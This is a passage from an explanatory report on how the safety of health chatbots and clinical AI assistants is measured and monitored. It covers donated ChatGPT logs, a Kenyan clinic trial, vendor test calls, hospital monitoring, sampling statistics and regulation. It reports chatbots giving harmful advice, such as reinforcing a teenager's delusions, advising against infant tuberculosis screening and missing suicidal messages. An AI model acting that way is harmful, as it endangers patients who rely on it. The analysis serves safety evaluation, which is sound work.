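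Roy Chowdhury and Garimella answer that the separate scores for likelihood, severity and safeguards also worsened, although their scales had not changed. But the judge gave those scores after considering the same questions about additional risk. The researchers could test for this bias by giving the judge a stranger's profile. If a stranger's illnesses raised the risk scores nearly as much as the user's own, most of the increase would come from the instructions.

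The profile may also describe the wrong person. Depending on the country, 46% to 64% of the health conversations were about the user's own health, and a mother's medical history is little help in judging a dose for her child. In other cases, ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations. The answer was still unsafe for the user, but ChatGPT would have had to ask more questions to avoid the danger.

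### How one in five conversations becomes more than half of users

Between 52% and 62% of the 754 people who discussed health had at least one high-risk conversation. The midpoint, 57%, is about 433 people, or about 35% of all 1,252 donors.

The per-user figure is much higher than the 22% of conversations because people who use ChatGPT more often have more chances of a high-risk one. If each conversation has the same independent chance p of being high-risk, a user with m conversations has this chance of at least one:

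chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Health conversations | Chance of at least one high-risk conversation if p is 22% |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 20 | 99% |

The median user had five health conversations. The observed share of users is below the 71% in the table, partly because many users had fewer than five and partly because risky conversations tend to come from the same users. Another year of chat histories would have raised the observed share even if ChatGPT had not changed.

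Scoring a conversation by its worst reply has a similar effect. Suppose the judge wrongly gives a high-risk score to 2% of safe replies. If these errors are independent, it will rate about 18% of completely safe ten-reply conversations as high-risk, which is not far below the study's overall rate. The judge's actual errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the effect smaller. To compare users or countries more fairly, researchers could score the same number of conversations from each person and the same number of replies from each conversation.

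### Did newer models give riskier answers?

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared the ChatGPT versions named in the export files. Among the 14,420 health conversations that used only one major model, the high-risk rate rose with each newer version in all four countries, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, though it hardly changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

| High-risk conversations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
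|---|---:|---:|---:|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 in every country, but each country had only 30 to 282 conversations with it. A rate of 10% based on 30 conversations would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%.

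The models may have become riskier. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer ones refuse less often and are less likely to stop and refer the user to a doctor. But longer conversations could produce the same trend. If every reply has a 3% chance of a high-risk score, the chance that a conversation contains at least one such reply is 11% with four replies and 31% with 12. That increase is about as large as the rise in India, even though the quality of the replies hasn't changed. The researchers adjusted for country and for what the user wanted, but they report no adjustment for conversation length. They could check whether length explains the trend by comparing only the first health reply in each conversation.

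People also changed what they used ChatGPT for. In a companion paper on the same donors, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 users' first three active months with their last three. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or thoughts rose by 13.7 percentage points. In the safety study, conversations about emotional wellbeing were high-risk two to four times as often as general health questions. The adjustment for what users wanted accounts for some of this change, but its categories are so broad that a question about a mild rash and one about chest pain both count as symptom questions.

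A change in who was using ChatGPT cannot explain the whole increase either. Among the 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, the high-risk rate was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. But the same person may ask harder questions after falling ill or coming to trust the assistant.

The rating scale may also penalise newer models for leaving out warnings. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that the share of language-model outputs with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Under the judge's rules, a reply with moderate or high risk loses one or two points if its safeguards are weak, so a newer model could give better medical advice and get a worse score. Whether that reflects a real loss of safety depends on which warning is missing, because an instruction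 to go to hospital today can save a life, but a standard reminder that ChatGPT is not a doctor probably protects few people.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded. To find out whether the models were responsible, researchers could give several hundred opening questions from 2023 to every version still available. Clinicians would then rate the replies without knowing which model produced them.

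### No clinician checked the ratings

The rating scale comes from *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), which tested chatbots' health and financial advice with invented users. The judge, OpenAI's o3, scored answers at about 5 out of 7 when given no information about the user, and at about 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable. Including up to five facts about such users in the question raised the lower score only to almost 4. Kempermann and colleagues call the lack of a comparison with experts' judgements a fundamental limitation.

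Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a different judge and real conversations, but they didn't compare the judge's ratings with clinicians' labels either. Instead, one of them read the 128 conversations that the judge had flagged as high-risk in a sample of 400, and found a specific fault in every one. This is weak support for the ratings, because the author's task was to name the fault, and a person looking for a fault in a long medical conversation will usually find one.

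The sample may not have been typical either. A simple random draw of 100 conversations from each country would contain about 91 high-risk conversations. This sample had 128, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that any unsafe replies the judge missed would make their estimates too low. False alarms would make them too high, however, and the check can't show which kind of error was more common. The measured 22% is compatible with very different true rates:

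| Unsafe conversations the judge catches | Safe conversations it wrongly flags | True rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 20% | 3% |
| 80% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 43% |

Two clinicians could narrow this range by reading 150 flagged and 150 unflagged conversations without seeing the ratings. They could then estimate the share of correct flags to within about 8 percentage points. Until then, the study is better evidence about which topics deserve attention than about how often ChatGPT's health advice is unsafe.

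### The Kenyan randomised trial

Even perfect ratings would not show whether anyone was hurt. Agweyu and colleagues measured patients' health directly in their trial at Penda Health's 16 clinics. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing whether the clinical officer had used the AI assistant. The researchers counted treatment as failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

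The trial had 9,691 patients. The analysis left out 90 whom the researchers lost touch with and 254 whose visits had involved more than one clinical officer. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely with the assistant.

| Outcome | With the assistant | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
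| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis, from 2,000 notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan, from 2,000 notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

Failure was slightly more common with the assistant, but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with it. This can happen when the two groups are spread differently across clinics. The trial assigned clinical officers rather than patients, so the balance between the groups varied by clinic. Agweyu and colleagues list 1,088 assisted and 401 unassisted patients at the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 90 and 585 at Pipeline.

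For example, suppose the assistant lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients, and from 1.0% to 0.8% at another clinic. The first clinic has 3,000 assisted and 1,000 unassisted patients, and the second has 1,000 assisted and 3,000 unassisted. The combined failure rates are then 2.5% with the assistant and 1.8% without it, so the assistant looks harmful overall even though it helped at both clinics.

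After adjustment, the trial's estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The raw counts give 1.5 more failures per 1,000, with an interval from about four fewer to seven more. The raw interval doesn't account for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The adjusted estimate is better, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is not strong evidence that the assistant works.

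The trial also can't rule out a substantial benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and the interval for the odds ratio includes a 45% reduction. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is a reasonable reading of the estimate but somewhat stronger than the interval supports.

### Why better ratings may not mean healthier patients

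Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover even if their treatment is imperfect. If the assistant improved treatment in 10% of visits and halved the failure rate in those visits, from 4% to 2%, the overall rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, say from 2.0% to 1.8%. Detecting that fall would take about 220,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for clustering.

Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, but it rarely affects whether a patient returns to the clinic the next week.

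Alternatively, the ratings may have exaggerated the improvement, because the assistant encouraged fuller notes and the reviewers judged care from those notes. The trial's narrower measures of care support this somewhat. Antibiotic decisions, including decisions not to prescribe, were correct for 42% of feverish patients with the assistant and 46% without it. Clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of assessed adults with the assistant and 5.5% without it. Neither difference is clear, and the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, so these results don't disprove the improvement.

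Good advice helps a patient only if the clinician follows it. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, family physicians considered 92% of the assistant's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Benefits and harms can also cancel out in a trial's results. If the advice prevented ten treatment failures and caused ten others, the trial would show no difference, even though the advice had harmed ten patients. Independent reviewers examined all 33 serious adverse events in the study, including six deaths, and linked none to the assistant. Reviewers can recognise a wrong drug fairly easily, but they have much more difficulty establishing that a patient would have lived if the assistant had suggested a diagnosis that nobody considered.

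### Follow-up calls

An operator that doesn't run a trial can still phone patients. Penda calls patients eight days after a visit to ask whether they feel better and whether they have sought care elsewhere. In Korom and colleagues' earlier study of the same assistant, about 61% of patients in both groups did not respond, so the researchers treated the answers as exploratory.

Equal response rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. Patients in one group might not answer because they are back at work, and patients in the other because they are in hospital. The missing answers also leave the overall rate of illness very uncertain. If 39% of patients respond and 4% of those still feel unwell, the rate among all patients could be from about 1.6% to 62.6%.

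The later trial lost touch with fewer than 1% of its patients. Research assistants kept calling every day, if necessary until two weeks after the last patient to join had finished follow-up. The trial had also excluded people who were unwilling or unable to be contacted, so routine patients would be harder to reach.

Calling everyone this persistently would be expensive. A clinic could instead pursue a random sample of 200 patients who didn't respond, then weight their answers to represent everyone who didn't respond.

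Penda also has a reporting system that lets any staff member raise a safety concern, though staff can report only the harms they hear about. For patients whose clinicians had the assistant, the study team asked whether an alert could have caused the harm, whether the alerts had failed to prevent it, or whether the clinician had missed or ignored an alert that could have prevented it. For the other patients, the team checked whether the hidden alerts could have helped. A review without this second check would miss cases where the assistant could have helped if clinicians had had it.

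### Linking conversations to health records

A clinic that matches the assistant's log to its own health records may miss a patient who goes to a different hospital, unless it can also search that hospital's records.

General chatbot conversations have no patient number linking them to health records, so the Danish researchers who searched psychiatric notes started with the records. According to PsyPost, they searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings such as "ChatJPT", and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. Aarhus University's *New research* also lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the most common problems.

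Reiter puts these cases at fewer than 0.1% of the patients who used the service. The number of cases rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus who worked on the study, attributes part of the increase to greater staff awareness. He calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. The search of the notes could not show what the chatbot had written, so nobody could judge whether its answers were unsafe or the patient had misread them.

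People who donate their chat histories could let researchers link them to their hospital records, which would provide the missing data on outcomes. A simple comparison could still be misleading. Suppose 5% of people go to hospital within a week of a high-risk answer and 3% do so after a low-risk one. The answers may have caused the difference, but sicker people may also ask the questions that chatbots handle worst. Researchers would need to compare people who reported the same symptom at similar severity.

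If ChatGPT wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, the person may at first stay at home, so a hospital visit isn't always a sign of harm. For such answers, researchers should measure how long people waited for treatment after first mentioning the symptom, and how ill they were when they arrived at the hospital.

### Harm that does not appear in the log

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers.

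The chatbot's operator had all these messages but not the hospital's diagnosis. Once her parents took the phone, the operator could see only that she had stopped writing. Users may also stop because they have solved the problem, found a better app or died, so reviewers shouldn't count an abandoned conversation as a good outcome.

The diagnosis alone would not have shown that the chatbot caused the illness. The girl also had a fever and cold symptoms, and her doctors tested extensively for a physical cause. Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, argues that cases like these can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish that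 it does. It adds that some patients tell their doctor they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who lose sleep, withdraw from other people and become increasingly absorbed in the chatbot over days or weeks, even though nothing in the conversation is overtly dangerous. A reviewer who rates one reply at a time could therefore approve every reply. Message timestamps might reveal lost sleep, but finding out whether the user has stopped seeing friends usually requires asking the user or someone close to them.

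The injured person may not be the user. In one of the donated conversations, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease. If the infant later became ill, the evidence would be in the infant's medical record, under a different name from the ChatGPT account.

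## Repeating reviews to monitor a system over time

After finding the double dose of paracetamol, the clinic in the invented case repairs its data feed and reviews a new sample some weeks later. If the rate of unsafe answers falls from 3% to 1%, the repair may have worked, but the second sample may also have included fewer children, the doctors may have judged the answers more leniently, or the drop may be due to chance. Repeated reviews monitor the system only if the clinic can tell these explanations apart, which it has to plan for before drawing the first sample.

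### Keeping the results comparable

The clinic should draw a random sample of the same size from the same sampling frame each period, say 500 consultations a month. It also needs to watch for changes in who uses the assistant and for what. Suppose 2% of answers about adults and 6% of answers about children are unsafe. If the share of children rises from 20% to 40% during the flu season, the overall rate rises from 2.8% to 3.6%, even though the assistant gives the same advice. The extra unsafe answers are real, so the clinic should report the 3.6%. It should also recalculate the rate with the old mix of patients, which gives 2.8% and shows that the assistant hasn't changed. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the same problem comparing ChatGPT versions, because people's questions had changed along with the models.

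Definitions have to stay the same too. If the clinic changes what counts as unsafe in June, its doctors should rate one sample under both the old and the new definition to link the two series. Stamatis and colleagues raised the number of flags a session needed between their September and December batches, so the two batches' counts of flagged sessions aren't directly comparable.

Reviewers' standards may also drift. Doctors who have read hundreds of harmless answers may start to skim, and doctors who have just found a serious error may become stricter. The clinic can detect this by adding anchor cases, which are old conversations with settled ratings, to each new batch without marking them. Suppose the reviewers flagged 45 of 50 unsafe anchors in January. In June they miss eight of those 45 but flag one they had missed before, for a total of 38. If their sensitivity had not changed, a split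 at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If 5% of answers were unsafe in both months, the reviewers' lower sensitivity would reduce the measured rate from 4.5% to 3.8%, ignoring false alarms.

Reviewers may come to recognise the anchors, so the clinic needs enough anchors to rotate. It also has to retire anchors when medical guidance changes, because the advice in them may no longer be correct.

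### How many conversations to read each period

The number of conversations needed to compare two periods is:

n in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations in each period. At ten minutes per conversation, that is about 385 hours of reading per period.

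| Change in the rate of unsafe answers | Conversations in each period | Hours in each period |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 3,900 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 385 |
| 1% to 3% | 760 | 127 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 47 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 33 |

These figures assume independent conversations. A design effect of 2, which the Kenyan reviewers planned for, would double them.

A clinic that reads 500 consultations a month can therefore notice a large deterioration quickly, but it will often miss a rise from 1% to 2%. It can improve its chances by comparing each new sample with a long baseline instead of with the previous month. After two years it will have read 12,000 consultations and will know its usual rate quite precisely. If that rate is 1%, detecting a rise to 2% takes about 980 new consultations, or two months' reading.

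### Control limits and sequential tests

If the clinic tests every month's result against its baseline at the usual 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Control limits reduce this risk by requiring a larger deviation:

upper limit = p + 3 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

With a baseline of 1% and 500 readings, the limit is 2.33%, so the clinic investigates if it finds 12 or more unsafe answers in a month instead of the expected five. Chance alone would produce that many in about 0.5% of months. But if the true rate doubles to 2%, the clinic has only a 30% chance of an alarm each month and will take more than three months on average to notice. False alarms also add up across measures, so a team that charts 20 independent measures with limits like this one can expect a false alarm about every ten months.

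A sequential test uses each rating as it arrives. In a common version called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, the clinic keeps a running score that starts at zero. To look for a rise from 1% to 2%, it adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01), or 0.69, for every unsafe answer. For every safe answer it adds ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99), which is about −0.01. The score never goes below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later deterioration. The clinic investigates when the score passes a threshold. With 500 readings a month, the approximate averages are:

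| Threshold | Time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 1% | Time to notice a rise to 2% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 13 months | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 3½ years | 7 weeks |
| 5 | 10 years | 9 weeks |

A lower threshold detects problems sooner but raises more false alarms. If the clinic chose a threshold that gave as few false alarms as the control limit, CUSUM would detect the doubling in about 11 weeks, compared with about 14. CUSUM is faster because it combines evidence across months. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every rating mostly adds false alarms instead, as it did in Li's experiments.

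### Acting on an alarm and checking the repair

The clinic should decide in advance who will investigate an alarm, how soon, and what would make it switch the assistant off. If reviewers confirm that even one answer could have killed a patient, the clinic should investigate that day, whatever the monthly rate. When the rate crosses a limit, the team can first check the anchors and the mix of patients, then look for a component that has changed, such as a model the provider updated without notice.

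The rate of unsafe answers can fall after a repair even if the repair did nothing, because an alarm often follows a month when the count was high by chance. If a clinic reviews 500 answers a month and the true rate stays at 1%, a month with 12 unsafe answers will be followed, on average, by one with five. A clinic that had made a useless change in between would see the rate fall by more than half and credit the change. It can avoid this mistake by repairing the system at half its sites first and comparing them with the others in the same month.

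### A steady chart can hide a poor screen

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates jAImes, a free German chatbot for patients and their families. The authors include the chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that runs it, but only neurologists with no ties to the developer or the foundation decided which errors were critical. A separate model read all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days and rated 88.6% of them as good. The monthly share ranged from 86.1% to 90.3%, a variation that chance could explain.

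Errors that every review misses don't appear on a chart of the results, so the system could look stable and safe. In one case, neurologists reviewed 224 conversations after a model's flags and users' complaints, and confirmed five critical errors. They then read 100 random conversations that the model had rated good and found four more. One was a recommendation of memantine, which is unsuitable for dementia in Parkinson's disease.

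Lange and colleagues warn against adding the four critical errors found in a sample of conversations rated good to the five found through flags and complaints, because the four must first be scaled up. A rate of 4% among all 1,803 conversations rated good would mean about 72 critical errors, with a range of roughly 30 to 180. If the reviewers applied the same standard to both groups, the flags and complaints led them to only about one critical error in 15. The steady monthly ratings mainly show that the screening model was consistent.

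Repeating the random check could show whether the screen is getting better or worse, but 100 conversations are too few for that. Distinguishing a 4% miss rate from an 8% one takes about 550 conversations in each round.

The review also came too late for a live service, because the model read the conversations in a single run after the 129 days had ended. One user had mentioned suicidal thoughts soon after a Parkinson's diagnosis and received no crisis contacts, and by the time anyone noticed, nobody could help. The service was anonymous, so the team couldn't have contacted the user even if it had noticed sooner.

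The developers then revised the crisis instructions and reran that conversation, and this time the emergency response appeared. Lange and colleagues claim only that they fixed this one failure, because other parts of the system had also changed. A broader check would use 60 different messages from people at risk. If all 60 received the right response, the failure rate for such messages would probably be below 5%, by the rule of three.

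### Releasing a system to a few users first

An operator can limit the damage from early faults by starting with a small group of users. McGee, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women*, describe such a release by Flo Health, which employs or pays all the authors. The company offered the chatbot to about 3% of eligible users, and reviewers read every response daily until they had accumulated 5,000. It had set limits for each level of harm beforehand:

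| Potential harm | Limit | Found in 5,195 dialogues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major | Below 0.02% | 0 |
| Considerable | Below 0.2% | 0 |
| Significant | Below 1% | 2 (0.04%) |
| Minor | Below 10% | 11 (0.21%) |

Setting limits in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. But these limits are poorly matched to the sample. One response with potential for major harm would have been 0.019% of the dialogues, still within the 0.02% limit. Finding none doesn't show that the true rate is below the limit either, since that would take about 15,000 dialogues without a case. The limit for inaccurate answers was 10%, so the observed rate of 0.90% could have risen elevenfold without triggering any action. McGee and colleagues themselves found fixed limits hard to interpret without considering where an error occurred and what safeguards were in place.

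The company had hoped to rely on a second model, the "Critic", for monitoring after the first 5,000 responses. The Critic had caught 95.76% of bad responses in a test with prepared examples, but after the release it missed errors with real users that clinicians found, so clinicians remained central to the monitoring.

For routine use, Flo planned to review at least 5% of dialogues each week, up to 50, plus any that the Critic or users flagged, but the study ended before that stage. Fifty a week is about 2,600 a year, roughly the number needed in each period to detect a doubling from 0.9%. The random review could therefore have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but the company would have needed to compare one whole year with the next to confirm a doubling.

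### Hippocratic AI's 307,000 calls

The largest published programme of this kind comes from Hippocratic AI, an American company whose voice assistant, Polaris, phones patients about matters such as appointments and medicines. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, from 2025, describes a four-stage framework of pre-implementation, tiered review, resolution and continuous monitoring. The company recruited 6,234 US clinicians (5,969 nurses and 265 physicians) to evaluate over 307,000 calls.

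Despite the study's name, these were test calls, not calls with patients. In Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the chief executive, Munjal Shah, says the company hired the clinicians to make 307,038 "test calls", about 49 each, and he counts 1.85 million patient calls separately. The company's 2026 paper, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, also places the evaluation before real-world deployment. The name can mislead even specialists. Lange and colleagues list the study among the closest comparisons to their own and place its calls in "a supervised voice-care setting".

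Clinicians posing as patients are useful testers because they recognise bad advice, but they know which symptoms to mention, and real patients often don't.

In the tiered review, the caller flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own trained nurses then decided whether the concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians settled the complex cases. Because the nurses and physicians reviewed only flagged calls, they could lower the error rate but not raise it.

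The company reports steady improvement from one version to the next:

| Version | Correct advice, 2025 report | Correct advice, 2026 paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before Polaris | About 80% | About 80% |
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 93.23% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 98.75% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 99.38% |
| Polaris 4.0 | – | 99.90% |

The improvement is too large to be explained by chance, but easier test calls could account for some of it. The reported error rate for Polaris 1.0 also changed from 3.2% to 6.8%, and the later figure makes the subsequent progress look greater. The 2026 paper elsewhere gives 99.58% for the final version tested, along with slightly different numbers of calls and clinicians. An outside auditor would ask for one fixed set of test calls that the company had run on every version.

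The last stage of the framework is a review of real patient calls. The 2026 paper gives no sample size, selection method or measure of agreement between reviewers for this stage, but it reports error rates for Polaris 4.0 from audits of live calls, such as 0.01% for medicines. At that rate, auditors would have to review 10,000 calls to expect one error, so the size of the audit matters a great deal.

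The same paper reports that the share of calls passed to a human, immediately or within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The drop could mean that the system stopped making unnecessary transfers or that it started missing emergencies. The paper reports that escalation errors also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%. To confirm this, outsiders would need to know how many calls without a transfer the auditors read.

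A later company page, Hippocratic AI's *A Multi-step Process to Ensure Safety*, reports 725,000 test calls and over 180 million patient interactions. It also says that real-world performance matched the tests, but supports this with a graph and gives no error rates. All of this evidence comes from the vendor. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports that over 95% of patient calls run on "auto-pilot", so an independent review of a few thousand of them would be more informative than another 100,000 test calls.

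### Monitoring inside a hospital

Stanford's hospitals monitor ChatEHR, a system that lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) divides this monitoring into three parts: whether the software runs properly, whether its answers are accurate, and whether it improves care or operations.

Some ChatEHR tools do one fixed task, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each tool, staff keep a set of patient records with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and rerun the tool on them whenever the underlying model changes. From time to time, they also extract some of these records again. If the data differ from the stored copy, the problem is in the data feed or in how staff write their notes. This check could have caught the missing unit in the invented case.

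Clinicians also record whether they agree with each recommendation. In a talk, Keyes, a Stanford data scientist, explained that when clinicians disagree more often, the team looks for a cause, such as a change in how doctors write notes. Collecting these judgements takes little extra work because clinicians make them anyway. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice tool's recommendations. But they see only the patients the tool selects, so the figure doesn't account for suitable patients it missed. Agreement could also rise because busy clinicians have stopped checking the recommendations.

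The open chat window is harder to monitor because users can ask anything and only about 5% of them leave feedback. The team therefore takes 10% of the conversations and uses software to split each summary of a patient's record into single claims and check them against the record. Between September and December 2025, 719 summaries contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, compared with 2.49 in 447 summaries from the July pilot. The share with no more than one unsupported claim rose from 44% to 50%, a borderline statistically significant difference. The pilot had only about 150 users and the later period many more, so the change may reflect different questions rather than a better system.

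Comparing models over the same month partly avoids that problem. Keyes described an August report in which GPT-4o mini made unsupported claims far more often than the other two models in use. The team recommended dropping that model.

### What Penda's daily figures could show

Penda's leaders monitored the tool mainly by tracking the share of visits "left in red". It started at 35–40% in both groups of clinicians. After the repairs and the coaching, it fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. Without the second group for comparison, an easier season or a change in the model could also have explained the fall. Korom and colleagues also show that the average hid differences between clinicians. The most responsive tenth reached zero, while those who ignored the most alerts got worse again towards the end.

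The figure is easy to collect because a model produces it, but that is also its weakness. Penda ranked clinicians by it, and a clinician can clear some alerts by adding a sentence to the note without treating the patient differently. An operator that makes such a measure a target should continue to have physicians rate a random sample of visits, to check that fewer red alerts still mean fewer errors.

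Penda's staff also filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the alerts. In three of the seven, an alert could have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. One of these three concerned an infant with low oxygen who died. The model had repeatedly recommended oxygen, but early in the rollout the red alerts didn't always appear. In three other reports, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course, and in the seventh, it could not have helped. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk.

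Twelve reports from almost 40,000 visits can't measure how often things go wrong, given that physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits they rated. Penda still needed the reports, because they drew attention to a death that would otherwise have been counted only as another visit left in red.

### Who has to monitor

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to systematically collect performance data throughout a system's life, but as of December 2026 this duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

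Medical device manufacturers already have such duties. The US rule on medical device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803, generally gives them 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to. Britain's post-market surveillance regulations, in force since June 2025, require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan and to report serious incidents within 15 days at most.

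Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. According to Lange and colleagues, an outside legal assessment found that jAImes was neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, because its purpose is to provide general information. The foundation monitored it voluntarily. Yet 45.7% of the conversations touched on medicines, and the chatbot recommended unsuitable ones. A general-purpose chatbot with no declared medical purpose can also fall outside the rules for medical devices and high-risk systems, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

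### Should reporting be compulsory?

The argument for a legal duty is that, without one, operators decide whether to review conversations, what to count and which results to publish. Hippocratic AI's two figures for Polaris 1.0 show how hard it is for outsiders to check results that operators publish voluntarily over time. Common definitions would also let a health ministry compare products.

Small operators could reasonably object to the cost. Reading for 385 hours costs about $46,000 per period at $120 an hour, the rate Shah and colleagues use for a Californian physician's time. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a charity might close its chatbot. jAImes had fewer than 2,300 conversations in its first four months, so its clinicians could not have detected a rise from 1% to 2% between two such periods even if they had read every conversation. A law could set the sample size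 according to the number of users and let small services report over longer periods.

The privacy objection is more serious. Under compulsory review, strangers would read conversations people believed were private, and operators might have to keep records they would otherwise delete. After the missed suicidal message, the jAImes team reconsidered anonymity and kept it, because people disclose more when nobody can identify them. A law could limit human reading to users who consent, but the published rate would then leave out everyone who refused.

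A duty to report only known harm would also reward operators for not reviewing conversations, because the operator that read the most would report the most errors and appear the least safe. A better law would require operators to read a random sample of a set size and publish how many conversations they read, how they chose them, how they defined an unsafe answer and how many they found. Readers could then see if a report of no unsafe answers was based on only 50 conversations.
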